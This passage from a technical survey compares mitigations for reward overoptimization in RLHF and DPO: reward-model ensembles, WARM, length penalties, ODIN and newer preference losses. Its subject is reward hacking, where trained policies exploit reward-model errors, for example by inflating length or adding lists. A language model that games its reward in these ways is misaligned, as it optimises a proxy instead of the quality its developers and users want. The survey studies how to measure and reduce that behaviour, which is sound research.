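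The earlier approximation for large β explains the tie. Near the reference policy, the gain in true quality is Cov(q, r)/β. The covariance of quality with an average of several scores is the average of the scores' covariances with quality, so at the same large β a mean ensemble gains as much as its members do on average. But the ensemble's scores vary less, so the policy achieves that gain with less KL divergence. An ensemble can then move the policy further with a lighter penalty, which is why comparisons at a shared β can mislead.

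### Errors that every member shares

Even the pretrain ensembles did not prevent several kinds of overoptimization. In helpful dialogue, about 8% of the responses in the preference data contained lists, but after training against an ensemble, about 50% of the model's responses did. Summaries became twice as long, and the passages they copied from the original post also became about twice as long. In a third task, which rewarded factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues found the same changes when they trained against individual members of the ensembles.

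Ensembles may estimate uncertainty well for borderline cases but underestimate it far from the training data. If the preferred responses in the data are slightly longer, every member may learn to reward length and keep rewarding it in responses longer than any in the training data. Their scores then agree, so a penalty on disagreement has no effect.

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove a general version of this limit. They treat the ensemble members as independent draws from the distribution of reward models that a training procedure produces, and assume that the policy solves the KL-penalized objective exactly. As n grows, the true quality of a policy trained on the mean of n members approaches that of a policy trained on the procedure's average reward model, and the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. If the average reward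 model is correct, training on a large enough ensemble is about as good as training on true quality. If the procedure is biased, adding members brings the policy closer to the optimum for the biased reward.

The guarantee is weak when the KL penalty coefficient β is small, which is also when overoptimization is worst. Its constant can be as large as exp(2M/β)/β, where M is the largest absolute reward. For M = 1 and β = 0.1, this is almost five billion, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee for an ensemble of five. The theorem's result about bias doesn't depend on this constant.

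How many independent models is an ensemble worth? Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give the formula

k / (1 + (k − 1)c)

for k models whose errors are equally large and have an average correlation of c. With c = 0.5, five models reduce the error variance only as much as 1.7 independent ones would, and no number of models is worth more than two. They also prove that the members' scores cannot reveal an error common to all of them. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the disagreement unchanged, so detecting such an error takes some outside measure of quality.

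Ensembles help more with errors that differ between training runs, such as those from fitting noisy labels. Consistent with this, Coste and colleagues found larger gains when labels were noisy. *Reusing Embeddings* (2025) reproduced the benefit with ensembles of ten small models that score a response from its embedding, a numerical summary of the text. The benefit shrank when fewer than 5% of the labels were wrong. That study trained its decision-tree models with default settings, so better regularization of a single model might have produced some of the same gain.

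Correcting errors that all the reward models in an ensemble share requires new information, most obviously new labels for the responses the policy now produces. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, collected new labels from a gold model, retrained the reward model and ran PPO again, for four rounds in all. Averaging the reward models from successive rounds gave no significant gain over using the latest one alone. They used a single, very light KL penalty (β = 0.0001), which should have made the single model easy to exploit, so this is fairly good evidence that fresh labels can replace this kind of ensemble. However, the older members had not been trained on responses from the latest policy, and an ensemble trained entirely on current data might do better.

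### Cheaper ensembles

Most of a reward model's computation happens in the large network that reads the response, so an ensemble can save computation by sharing that network. In *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) attached three scoring heads to one network and used the lowest of the three scores. The network had 1.3 billion parameters, and the gold model had 6.7 billion. Over 15 epochs of PPO, the three-head model produced gold scores similar to those from three separate reward models, while the gold score under standard PPO rose and then fell, as usual.

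This is good evidence that three heads on a shared network can replace three separate models, but not that either beats a tuned baseline. The paper lists no KL coefficient among its PPO settings, and Ahmed and colleagues chose the long runs to provoke overoptimization. The three separate models prevented overoptimization after three epochs of reward model training but not after one, whereas the shared network needed only one. Because the heads use the same internal features, they seem especially likely to share errors.

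WARM, one of the mitigations that Fu and colleagues retested, averages the weights of several reward models into a single model. In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned up to ten models from the same pretrained model, varying the data order, learning rate and dropout rate. Averaging works because models fine-tuned from the same starting point stay close enough to each other, whereas averaging the weights of unrelated networks would normally produce nonsense. The averaged model takes no more compute to run than one reward model. A team that has already trained several reward models to search for good settings can reuse them instead of discarding all but the best.

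Ramé and colleagues use a simplified model to show why averaging weights, as WARM does, might resist noisy labels. If each training run learns a feature with probability p, averaging the models' scores scales that feature's effect by p, while averaging their weights scales it by p². A quirk that one run in five learns therefore keeps 20% of its effect under score averaging but 4% under weight averaging. A bias that every run learns keeps its full effect under both, so WARM cannot remove shared errors either.

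WARM's headline result is a 79.4% win rate over a policy trained with one reward model. The baseline had some advantages. Its reward model was the most accurate of the individual ones on a separate test set, and its policy came from step 3,000, well before the end of the longer runs. Its β was chosen less carefully, since Ramé and colleagues used the same value for every method, 0.003 when labels were clean and 0.01 when a quarter were wrong. They also tried three values, from 0.001 to 0.01, for both WARM and the single model, and found that WARM's best β was lower, much as in the dialogue results above. They ran a two-member ensemble as a control, but not a full-size one.

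Fu and colleagues retested WARM and found it no better than plain PPO at each run's best checkpoint. Their models, tasks and judges differed from those of Ramé and colleagues, so this does not refute the original result. Ramé and colleagues themselves found a limit to the gains, since averaging ten models instead of six delayed overoptimization but did not raise the peak.

### One larger reward model at a similar cost

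The resources used for five reward models could instead go to a single larger one. Nobody seems to have published a direct comparison of these options in 2025 or 2026, but the results from Eisenstein and colleagues allow an approximate one. Five models of 220 million parameters have 1.1 billion in total, 43% more than one model of 770 million. Five models of 770 million have 3.85 billion, 28% more than one of 3 billion. The ensembles are therefore moderately larger in the comparison below, which again uses the mean and each method's best β for reinforcement learning.

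| | Five 220M, fine-tune | Five 220M, pretrain | One 770M | Five 770M, fine-tune | Five 770M, pretrain | One 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, best-of-64 win rate | 70.0% | 72.1% | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% | 85.3% |
| Dialogue, best-of-32 win rate | 74.1% | 75.2% | 75.9% | 77.6% | 79.2% | 77.9% |
| Summaries, RL score | −0.39 | −0.34 | 1.51 | 1.66 | 2.04 | 1.73 |
| Dialogue, RL score | 1.50 | 1.75 | 1.83 | 2.20 | 2.29 | 2.32 |

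The fine-tune ensemble does worse than the larger model in all eight comparisons, though sometimes by very little. The pretrain ensemble beats the larger model in two of the eight, both at the larger size. Eisenstein and colleagues did not design their experiments for this comparison, and the evaluator belongs to the same model family as the reward models. Still, the results suggest that using a larger model helps more than ensembling when the reward models are small, and that pretrain ensembles become competitive as the reward models grow.

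Studies of language model pretraining also give mixed results. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) compared ensembles with one larger model at the same total size or training compute, and most of the ensembles had a higher loss. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) found the reverse for sufficiently large models. For example, two models of 300 million parameters beat one of 600 million. It also found that the best training settings differ between a single model and the members of an ensemble. The second study may be closer to reward modeling, where preference data is usually scarcer than compute. But both studies measured how well models predict text, and a lower loss does not necessarily make a reward model harder to exploit.

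With a tuned β, ensembles still have a modest gain over one reward model of the same size, and the gain is most reliable when the members come from different pretraining runs. But the developer must keep several reward models in memory and score every sampled response with each of them. This took relatively little memory and compute for Coste and colleagues, whose five reward models together were less than a sixth the size of the policy, but it would take much more with reward models as large as the policy. Separate pretraining runs require far more compute still, and most developers have only one pretrained model of a given kind. For them, a fine-tune ensemble or WARM makes the most sense once they are already using the largest reward model they can get, because otherwise a larger one would probably help at least as much.

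## Do dedicated length fixes beat a simple length penalty or length normalization?

An ensemble cannot correct an error that all its members share, and the best-known shared error is a tendency to overrate long responses. Developers know about this error in advance, so they can target it directly. A length penalty subtracts a small amount from the reward for each token, while length normalization divides a response's score by its number of tokens. More elaborate fixes redesign the reward model or the loss, and they are worth the added complexity only if they beat these simple corrections, not just an uncorrected baseline.

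### Why length is hacked so often

*ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) calls verbosity the most common pattern of reward hacking in practice. It starts with a mild bias toward longer responses in the preference data. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) studied three datasets. Always choosing the longer response would match the label on 55.7% of pairs in WebGPT (long answers to general questions, labeled by humans), 59.6% in Stack (technical answers ranked by upvotes) and 63.1% in RLCD (conversations with machine-generated preferences).

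Reward models trained on these datasets relied on length more than one would expect from such figures. Among eight responses to the same prompt, the average correlation between length and reward was 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD. Singhal and colleagues also tracked how confidently the reward model ranked each training pair over several epochs. It stayed close to undecided on most pairs, and where it was confident, it mostly favored the longer response, even when the shorter one was labeled as better. A small number of easy, length-biased pairs may therefore account for much of what these reward models learn.

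Length is also the easiest form of hacking to test, because anyone can count tokens and compare responses of similar length, without a gold model. Singhal and colleagues sorted responses into bins 20 tokens wide and measured how much PPO raised the reward within each bin. These gains made up only 2% of the total reward gain on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. The rest came from moving to longer responses. (Stack's SFT model already wrote answers close to the length limit, which left PPO less room to lengthen them.)

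Judges can reward length too, so a paper's ranking of methods may depend on whether it corrects for length. In *SimPO*, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) trained a Mistral model with several preference losses. One of them, CPO, produced responses 79% longer than DPO's. CPO beat DPO on AlpacaEval 2's raw win rate, 28.8% to 24.9%, but lost after the correction for length, 23.8% to 26.8%.

Longer answers can contain more useful information, so they are not always worse. Not every reward model favors them, either. When Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model for harmlessness, its scores correlated with length at about −0.3, and PPO did not lengthen the responses. They suggest this is because a short refusal is often harmless.

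### A reward made only of length

Singhal and colleagues replaced the learned reward model with a formula that ignores everything about a response except its length:

R(y) = 1 − | length(y)/L − 1 |

The reward is highest when the response has L tokens. The researchers set L at 156 for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD, then ran PPO on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. Twelve simulated annotators, built on OpenAI models, compared each result with the SFT model on 500 prompts. As a further control, the researchers drew eight responses from the SFT model and kept the longest.

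| Win rate over the SFT model (average tokens) | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, learned reward model | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| PPO, length-only reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| PPO, length-only reward, no KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight SFT responses | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

With 500 prompts, a win rate near 57% has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so the length-only reward did as well as the learned one on all three datasets. A 58% win rate over the SFT model therefore does not show that a reward model learned anything beyond length.

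Annotators' preference for long answers cannot fully explain these results. On WebGPT and RLCD, keeping the longest of eight SFT responses gave longer text than PPO with the length-only reward, but a much lower win rate. Dropping the KL penalty also lengthened the responses on these two datasets and lowered the win rate, by 13 points on RLCD. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty prevents repetitive padding, so the policy has to write more descriptive answers to reach the target length. If so, part of the benefit that papers credit to a reward model may come from the KL penalty and a modest increase in length.

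### Simple fixes within PPO

The obvious remedy is a larger KL coefficient, since a policy that stays near the SFT model should also stay near its length. Singhal and colleagues had chosen β = 0.04 as the value that worked best, and they tried 0.12 as an alternative. (Larger values stopped training from converging.) They also tried a length penalty,

R′ = R + (1 − length(y)/N) · s

where N is roughly the SFT model's average length and s is a running estimate of the standard deviation of the rewards. On WebGPT, N was 100, so each extra 100 tokens cost one standard deviation of reward. Two other fixes were reward scaling, which normalizes rewards with a running mean and standard deviation, and leaving very long responses out of the updates. The table gives win rates against standard PPO, so anything below 50% is a loss.

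| Win rate against standard PPO (average tokens) | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 42% (100) | 42% (203) | 37% (59) |
| β = 0.12 instead of 0.04 | 45% (120) | 45% (250) | 43% (97) |
| Reward scaling | 49% (128) | 46% (249) | 41% (82) |
| Length penalty | did not converge | did not converge | 44% (72) |
| Leaving out long responses | 48% (127) | did not converge | did not converge |

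On WebGPT, the larger β cut the average response from 230 tokens to 120, but it also eliminated more than half of PPO's gain over the SFT model. Reward scaling shortened responses nearly as much with no significant loss. On the other two datasets, the larger β lowered the win rate and barely changed the length. So raising β is a poor way to control length specifically, because it limits good changes along with bad ones. The annotators may have favored longer responses, though, and the 45% win rate for responses half as long might have been higher with a judge that corrects for length.

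The length penalty converged only on RLCD. On WebGPT and Stack, the reward failed to rise during training, so a developer cannot count on this simple fix working. The reward model may explain the failure on WebGPT. If 98% of the reward gain comes from length, a penalty that cancels the benefit of length leaves PPO with almost nothing to learn. This explanation is less convincing for Stack, where about half of the gain came from other sources.

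A gentler penalty might have worked on Stack. Singhal and colleagues tied the penalty's strength to the standard deviation of the rewards and did not report trying smaller multiples. They did try several other forms, such as a penalty that applies only beyond a threshold, and found that stricter versions generally made convergence worse. The two failures are therefore evidence against a length penalty of fixed strength, but only weak evidence against a tuned one.

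Balancing the preference data by length did better than any of these fixes on one dataset, Stack. Singhal and colleagues removed pairs until the preferred response was longer about as often as it was shorter, and by about as much. On Stack, PPO with the resulting reward model wrote responses of 148 tokens, shorter than the SFT model's, and beat standard PPO in 57% of comparisons. But on WebGPT, balancing left the reward model barely better than chance, with an accuracy of 52.6%. On RLCD, the correlation between length and reward fell only from 0.67 to 0.62, and the trained policy lost to standard PPO. Balancing seems to work only when the data has features other than length that a reward model can easily learn.

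### ODIN: a reward model with a separate output for length

ODIN, a method from Chen and colleagues, is meant to remove length from the reward model without discarding data. An ordinary reward model ends in one linear layer, or head, that turns the network's internal representation of a response into a score. ODIN has two heads on the same network, one for quality (r_Q) and one for length (r_L). Training combines three losses.

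- A ranking loss, which is the usual Bradley-Terry loss applied to the sum r_Q + r_L. The two heads together have to predict which response people preferred.
- A correlation loss, |corr(r_Q, length)| − corr(r_L, length), computed over each training batch. It pushes the correlation between quality score and length toward zero and the correlation between length score and length toward one.
- An orthogonality loss, the absolute value of the dot product of the two heads' weights, which makes the heads read different directions in the representation.

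The quality head could satisfy the last two losses by shrinking its weights to zero, so Chen and colleagues normalize the weights. After training the heads, they discard the length head and train the policy on r_Q alone.

On held-out pairs from OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations that people wrote and ranked, the quality head's scores had almost no correlation with response length (−0.03). The head was nearly as accurate as an ordinary reward model (69.2% versus 70.1%), even though people preferred the longer response in 66% of the pairs.

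The quality head still tends to favor longer responses, even though its scores have zero correlation with length. When the preferred response was the shorter one, the head ranked the pair correctly only 45.4% of the time, up from 39.3% for the ordinary reward model. Together with its 82.4% accuracy on the other pairs, this implies that it chose the longer response in about 73% of all pairs, compared with 78% for the ordinary model. This may be because the correlation loss treats a batch's preferred and rejected responses separately, so it mostly compares responses to different prompts. A head can have no correlation with length across prompts and still favor the longer of two answers to the same prompt, which is the comparison that matters most in reinforcement learning.

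### ODIN against a heavily searched baseline

Few papers on mitigations treat their baseline as fairly as Chen and colleagues do. They plot a judge's score against average response length for every run and draw the Pareto front, which is the best score each method reaches at each length. This removes the advantage of longer responses and shows how the methods compare at many lengths instead of at one arbitrary setting.

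The PPO search covered three learning rates, four values of β, three clipping ranges, three settings for reward clipping (including none) and three sizes of experience batch. PPO's clipping range has no effect with the smallest experience batch, which leaves 252 distinct combinations. One run took about 11 hours on eight GPUs, so the complete grid would need around 22,000 GPU-hours. Some runs with the smallest β were not finished, but the baseline still received far more tuning than most baselines do. Its front also includes runs with a length penalty, while ODIN's results come from a smaller search without reward clipping or a length penalty.

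GPT-4 compared each policy with the starting model, Vicuna-7B, on 300 prompts. ODIN's front lay above the baseline's at every average length of 210 tokens or more, with both PPO and ReMax, a simpler algorithm without a value network. Vicuna's own responses averaged 220 tokens. ODIN's lead is more credible because the baseline had the larger hyperparameter search.

Tuning alone also raised the baseline's front. Narrowing PPO's clipping range, which limits how much one update can change the policy, added about 2.5 points when reward clipping was off. The score is 50 plus the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses, so changing about four of a policy's 300 comparisons from losses to wins would add 2.5 points. With reward clipping on, the narrowest and the widest range both did better than the middle one. Chen and colleagues found no simple rule for tuning all these settings together,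 and they present ODIN partly as a way to avoid the search.

The direct comparison with a length penalty is somewhat weaker. The penalty was α times the number of tokens, with α tuned over four values for PPO and six for ReMax. Unlike the fixed-strength version, it trained successfully and raised the front, though by less than ODIN did. Chen and colleagues had too little compute to run the penalty with as many of the other settings, so they compared only settings they had run for every method. Within that subset the penalty had more data points than ODIN, because each setting was run with several values of α. But the best clipping range or β for a penalized reward may lie outside the subset, in which case the plot understates how well the penalty can perform.

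Eight college students also preferred responses from policies trained with ODIN to those from policies trained with a length penalty, at each of three matched average lengths between roughly 220 and 265 tokens. Their preference was stronger at the greater lengths. This is modest support, because each comparison used 60 prompts and policies that GPT-4 had already rated best, but it doesn't depend on how an AI judge treats length.

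### ODIN in a later test

ODIN did much worse when Fu and colleagues included it in their comparison of mitigations for PPO. After one epoch, its policy won 0% of length-corrected comparisons with the SFT model. Its responses were the longest of any method tested, about four times as long as the SFT model's and 1.8 times as long as plain PPO's. At its best checkpoint, ODIN won 69.0%, compared with 70.5% for plain PPO at its best. Among the methods' best checkpoints, ODIN's had the highest MT-Bench score, 5.06 to plain PPO's 4.94, but MT-Bench has only 80 questions and distinguishes poorly between methods.

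The two results are compatible. Chen and colleagues showed that ODIN scores higher at a given length over runs of about 700 steps, counting the best checkpoints. Fu and colleagues deliberately trained until plain PPO collapsed, used a smaller policy and different data, and reported only one configuration of ODIN.

ODIN produced the longest responses even though it is designed to reduce length. It stops rewarding length but does not penalize it, so responses can still grow if the policy learns another exploit that uses many tokens, such as repetition. A length penalty would at least have lowered the reward for those extra tokens. The quality head's remaining preference for the longer of two answers could also have contributed. Either way, ODIN does not replace a good stopping rule.

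### Length corrections for DPO

DPO also lengthens responses, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia models on dialogue and summarization. In the dialogue data, preferred responses averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7, yet the DPO model's responses were about twice as long as either.

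Three corrections are easiest to compare with some shorthand. Let h(y) = log[ π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ], the log ratio from the DPO loss, and let |y| be the number of tokens in a response. Ordinary DPO minimizes

−log σ( β h(y⁺) − β h(y⁻) )

Length-regularized DPO, which Park and colleagues propose, minimizes

−log σ( β h(y⁺) − β h(y⁻) + α|y⁺| − α|y⁻| )

Subtracting α|y| from the reward in the usual penalized objective and repeating the DPO derivation gives this loss, so it is the direct counterpart of a length penalty in PPO. The α|y⁺| term has a plus sign, even though it comes from a penalty, because the loss treats part of each preference as due to length. If the preferred response is longer, its length already explains some of the choice, and less remains for the policy to learn.

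Length-normalized DPO divides each log ratio by the number of tokens:

−log σ( (β/|y⁺|) h(y⁺) − (β/|y⁻|) h(y⁻) )

SimPO, from Meng and colleagues, also divides by length but drops the reference policy and adds the margin γ:

−log σ( (β/|y⁺|) log π(y⁺|x) − (β/|y⁻|) log π(y⁻|x) − γ )

To see the effect of dividing by length, suppose one response has 200 tokens, the other has 100, and training has raised the log-probability of every token in both by 0.01. Then h is 2 for the long response and 1 for the short one, although the policy has treated their tokens identically. The margin is the quantity inside σ, and the update weight, σ(−margin), determines how strongly the pair still changes the policy.

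| | Longer response preferred: margin | Update weight | Shorter response preferred: margin | Update weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.48 | −0.1 | 0.52 |
| Length-regularized DPO, β = 0.1, α = 0.01 | 1.1 | 0.25 | −1.1 | 0.75 |
| Length-normalized DPO, any β | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

Ordinary DPO scores the long response slightly higher because it has more tokens. Length normalization scores the two responses equally. Length regularization goes further, so the model learns three times as much from the pair when the shorter response wins as when the longer one does.

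Normalization also changes the size of the updates. Ordinary DPO gives every token the same weight, so a 200-token response has twice the total influence of a 100-token one. Dividing by length gives both responses the same total influence. For responses of around 150 tokens, a β of 15 in length-normalized DPO gives each token about the same weight as a β of 0.1 in ordinary DPO.

SimPO has another reason to normalize, because it uses raw log-probabilities. If a 200-token preferred response averages a log-probability of −1.0 per token and a 100-token rejected response averages −1.2, their sums are −200 and −120. The preferred response has a much lower sum even though its tokens are more likely on average. Without normalization, the policy would have to make up this gap of 80 by inflating the probability of long text.

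### A length term compared with a larger β

Park and colleagues came close to testing a length penalty against a tuned KL coefficient. They trained ordinary DPO with the KL coefficient β at 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5, and length-regularized DPO with the same values and two settings of the length coefficient α. Raising β to 0.5 or adding the length term at a smaller β shortened the responses. At the same average length, the length term gave win rates close to 20% higher on dialogue and 15% higher on summarization, with GPT-4 as the judge. The length-regularized models had also moved further from the reference policy. A larger β kept responses short by preventing most kinds of change, while the length term let the policy keep changing in other ways.

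At the same β, however, the length term shortened responses without significantly changing the win rate, which rose slightly on dialogue and fell slightly on summarization. That is a useful result given a judge that favors length. It also means that the 15–20% gains are relative to an ordinary DPO run that used a β five times the common default of 0.1 and had learned relatively little.

The comparison also depends on when training stops. With β = 0.1 on dialogue, ordinary DPO reached its highest win rate in the first tenth of an epoch, when its responses were already almost twice as long as the SFT model's. After that, only length and KL divergence kept rising. The length-regularized run improved steadily for two epochs and finished with a higher win rate, about half the response length and less than 40% of the KL divergence. Park and colleagues compare the two at the end of training, well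 after ordinary DPO's peak. Stopping DPO early would narrow the gap in KL divergence and perhaps in win rate, but it would not shorten responses much, because their length had nearly doubled by then.

None of this prevents overoptimization in general. Rafailov and colleagues, who include several researchers from the work by Park and colleagues, applied the same length term to a 2.8-billion-parameter model in a 2024 study. The term changed the trade-off between KL divergence and win rate, but the win rate still rose and then fell, and the researchers thought the term might make overoptimization worse. A policy that can no longer gain from length can still exploit other errors in what it has learned from the preferences.

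They also measured how much of DPO's implied reward a response's length could explain. The share was larger for the smallest model than for the bigger ones, and when the policy had stayed close to the reference policy. They suggest that a model relies on the simplest feature available when it has limited capacity or can't move far from the reference policy. A heavy KL penalty may therefore limit how long responses grow while making length a larger part of what the policy learns.

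### Length corrections against tuned DPO

Meng and colleagues test the length term more strictly, because they tuned the baseline. They searched four learning rates for every method. For DPO they also searched three values of β, which made 12 settings. Length-regularized DPO added four values of α, which made 48 settings. The fifth row below repeats the fourth with preference labels from a stronger reward model. Win rates are from AlpacaEval 2 with its length correction.

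| | DPO | Length-regularized DPO | Length-regularized DPO's response length relative to DPO | SimPO's response length relative to DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, base | 15.1% | 17.4% | −10% | +26% |
| Mistral, instruct | 26.8% | 27.3% | −1% | +21% |
| Llama 3, base | 18.2% | 17.6% | −4% | +13% |
| Llama 3, instruct | 40.3% | 41.1% | −2% | −3% |
| Llama 3, instruct, better labels | 48.2% | 48.0% | −3% | −11% |

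The length term adds about half a point on average, which is less than the standard deviation of a single win rate (1.0 to 1.4 points), even though DPO with the term was tuned over four times as many settings. Only the first Mistral model shows a noticeable gain. When DPO is properly tuned and the judge is corrected for length, a dedicated length term adds very little in most of these cases.

SimPO's responses were longer than DPO's in three of the five settings, even though its loss divides by length. Length normalization removes an unintended reward for long responses but does not penalize them. SimPO still had a higher length-corrected win rate than DPO in every row, so the extra length was not its only advantage.

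Removing length normalization from SimPO lowered the length-corrected win rate from 21.5% to 11.9% on the base Mistral model and from 32.1% to 19.1% on the instruct model. These drops may exaggerate the importance of normalization, because the unnormalized loss needs a much smaller β and Meng and colleagues list no separate hyperparameter search for that version.

The SimPO paper tested DPO with length normalization. This clearly helped only on the base Mistral model, where preferred responses in the training data tended to be longer. It gave no benefit on the instruct model, whose preferred and rejected responses had similar lengths. The paper attributes the limited benefit to DPO's reference policy. A long response has a low log-probability under both the trained policy and the reference policy, so taking their ratio already cancels much of the effect of length. Across held-out responses,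 the rank correlation between length and average log-probability was 0.82 for SimPO without normalization, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for SimPO.

Some open post-training recipes have nevertheless adopted length-normalized DPO. The Allen Institute for AI chose it for Tülu 3, released in 2024, after comparing it with ordinary DPO, SimPO and PPO, and reused the recipe for its OLMo 2 models. The institute based this choice on average scores over a broad set of benchmarks, including mathematics and factual knowledge, so the choice suggests that normalization works well in general but is only weak evidence about length hacking.

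Newer losses do more than divide by length. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) proposes LD-DPO, which rewrites the likelihood in the DPO loss to separate a preference for verbosity from the rest of the information in a response. The paper reports better performance than existing methods with responses 10–40% shorter. But a large enough α will also shorten responses, so a more demanding test compares the method with a length penalty tuned to give responses of the same length, as in the ODIN plots. Such tests still seem to be rare for the methods of 2025 and 2026.

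A quick first check for a developer using DPO is to compare the lengths of the preferred and rejected responses in the training data. If they are similar, a tuned β will probably do about as well as any of these corrections. If the preferred responses are clearly longer, length normalization is worth trying first because it adds no setting beyond DPO's existing β.

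## Do newer preference losses beat tuned DPO?

A length term is one of many proposed changes to DPO's loss. Others replace the logistic function, drop the reference policy or add a second loss, and the papers that propose them usually report a gain over DPO. Two large studies have since tuned many of these losses under the same conditions, and most of the gains over DPO on ordinary benchmarks shrank to about the size of the noise. Losses with similar benchmark results may still differ in overoptimization, because scores can peak at the same level under two losses and then fall at very different rates.

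### Eight losses in one pipeline

Gorbatovski and colleagues compared DPO with seven alternatives and sorted the eight losses into two kinds. Pairwise losses (DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO) depend only on the gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected responses. Pointwise losses (APO-Zero, NCA, Cal-DPO and ASFT) push the preferred response's score up and the rejected response's score down separately, although Cal-DPO also contains a pairwise term.

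ORPO and ASFT show the difference most clearly, because both score a response by its log odds,

o(y) = log[ p / (1 − p) ]

where p is the policy's probability for the response, normalized for length. Once each has a coefficient β, the two losses are

ORPO: −log σ( β o(y⁺) − β o(y⁻) )

ASFT: −log σ( β o(y⁺) ) − log σ( −β o(y⁻) )

The original versions of ORPO and ASFT have no β and no reference policy. They train a pretrained model in a single stage, on the sum of a preference loss and a supervised loss on the preferred responses. Gorbatovski and colleagues moved the supervised training into a separate first stage, as DPO does. With Llama 3.1 8B, this raised ORPO's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 14.8% to 24.1%, compared with 23.4% for DPO. ASFT's rose only from 14.5% to 16.4%.

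Adding β and tuning it helped further than tuning only the learning rate at β = 1, the value implicit in the original losses. On Reddit summaries, tuning β raised ORPO's win rate by 7.0 points and ASFT's by 43.4. On AlpacaEval 2, the gains were 3.46 points for ORPO and 8.27 for ASFT. ASFT's best β for summaries was 0.001. Someone who used ASFT as a baseline on this task without adding a β could therefore have reported a 40-point improvement for a method no better than the others.

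### The tuned scores

For the main comparison, the researchers tried at least six values of β for each loss and, with some exceptions, four learning rates. The whole project took about 651 GPU-days. For the summarization results in the table below, GPT-4o compared summaries with human-written references. AlpacaEval 2 scores are corrected for length, and Arena-Hard is a second chat benchmark with an AI judge. The mathematics column gives average accuracy on six tests that need no judge.

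| | Summaries, Llama 3B | AlpacaEval 2, Llama 3B | AlpacaEval 2, Llama 8B | Arena-Hard, Llama 8B | Mathematics, Qwen 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 91.2% | 11.4% | 26.8% | 19.0% | 32.8% |
| IPO | 91.4% | 11.2% | 28.2% | 19.1% | 32.3% |
| SimPO | 91.6% | 10.6% | 27.7% | 21.5% | 31.5% |
| ORPO | 90.2% | 10.7% | 28.3% | 20.9% | 32.8% |
| APO-Zero | 92.6% | 10.4% | 23.2% | 17.3% | 30.8% |
| NCA | 91.8% | 10.3% | 23.2% | 15.1% | 30.8% |
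| Cal-DPO | 91.4% | 10.6% | 23.2% | 15.2% | 31.0% |
| ASFT | 87.2% | 10.6% | 20.8% | 13.5% | 30.8% |

Seven of the eight losses have win rates above 90% on summaries. With 500 prompts, a win rate near 91% has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so this test cannot rank those seven. DPO's win rate is also already so high that a better loss could improve on it only slightly.

Gorbatovski and colleagues write that after tuning, "all methods perform similarly or worse than DPO". Their tables support "similarly" better than "worse". With the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, DPO scores lowest of the four pairwise losses on both chat benchmarks, 1.4 points behind ORPO on AlpacaEval 2 and 2.5 points behind SimPO on Arena-Hard. With Mistral 7B, IPO scores highest on AlpacaEval 2 and SimPO on Arena-Hard. But DPO has the highest AlpacaEval 2 score with the smaller Llama model and the highest mathematics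 average with both sizes of Qwen. Most of these leads are small compared with the uncertainty, which is about 0.8 points (one standard error) on AlpacaEval 2 and 1.9 points either way (the confidence interval) on Arena-Hard.

ORPO's lead on AlpacaEval 2 also depends on a single good setting. When each loss's score is averaged over its three best settings, ORPO gets 25.7%, behind DPO at 26.2%, SimPO at 27.0% and IPO at 27.1%.

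The search was less even than the description suggests, and not in DPO's disfavor. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, DPO had six values of β and three learning rates, or 18 combinations. SimPO had seven values of β at one learning rate, so its small lead cannot come from a larger search. (SimPO did benefit from earlier tuning, because the researchers fixed its margin at a ratio that its inventors recommend and tried one learning rate on the grounds that the data and model size were the same.)

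DPO might still improve with more tuning. On the chat data, it did best with both Llama models at 10⁻⁶, the highest learning rate tried. Its results got steadily worse at lower rates, so the researchers dropped the lowest one. They also trained every loss for one epoch without tuning when to stop. A slightly higher learning rate or an earlier checkpoint could help DPO close a gap of one or two points, though the other losses might gain from these changes too.

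The range of β probably matters more. DPO's best β was 0.05 for summaries, 0.01 for chat with the smaller Llama model and 0.003 for chat with the larger one. A paper that left β at the common default of 0.1 would have set it 2 to 33 times too high. This may help explain why SimPO's lead was larger in its own paper, where Meng and colleagues searched three values of β for DPO and found SimPO ahead by 6.4 points on their base Mistral model. Its lead here is 0.8 points on Llama 8B. The models differ, so the finer search here may explain only part of the change.

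### Why pairwise losses did better

After tuning, the remaining difference is between pairwise and pointwise losses. With Llama 8B, every pairwise loss beats every pointwise loss on both chat benchmarks, by an average of about 5 points on each. Of the 70 ways to assign the eight losses to a first and second group of four, putting the pairwise losses first gives the largest gap in favor of the first group, so the p-value is 1/70, or 0.014. The same ordering holds with Mistral 7B and in mathematics with Qwen 14B. With the smaller Llama and Qwen models, the results are mixed or close.

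The eight losses differ in many ways, so comparing group averages could mislead. ORPO and ASFT are a cleaner comparison because they use the same score, and ORPO leads by 7.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 with Llama 8B. Gorbatovski and colleagues also took two other scores from recent papers and built a pairwise and a pointwise loss from each. In mathematics with Qwen 14B, the pairwise loss won by 2.4 points with one score and 0.9 with the other.

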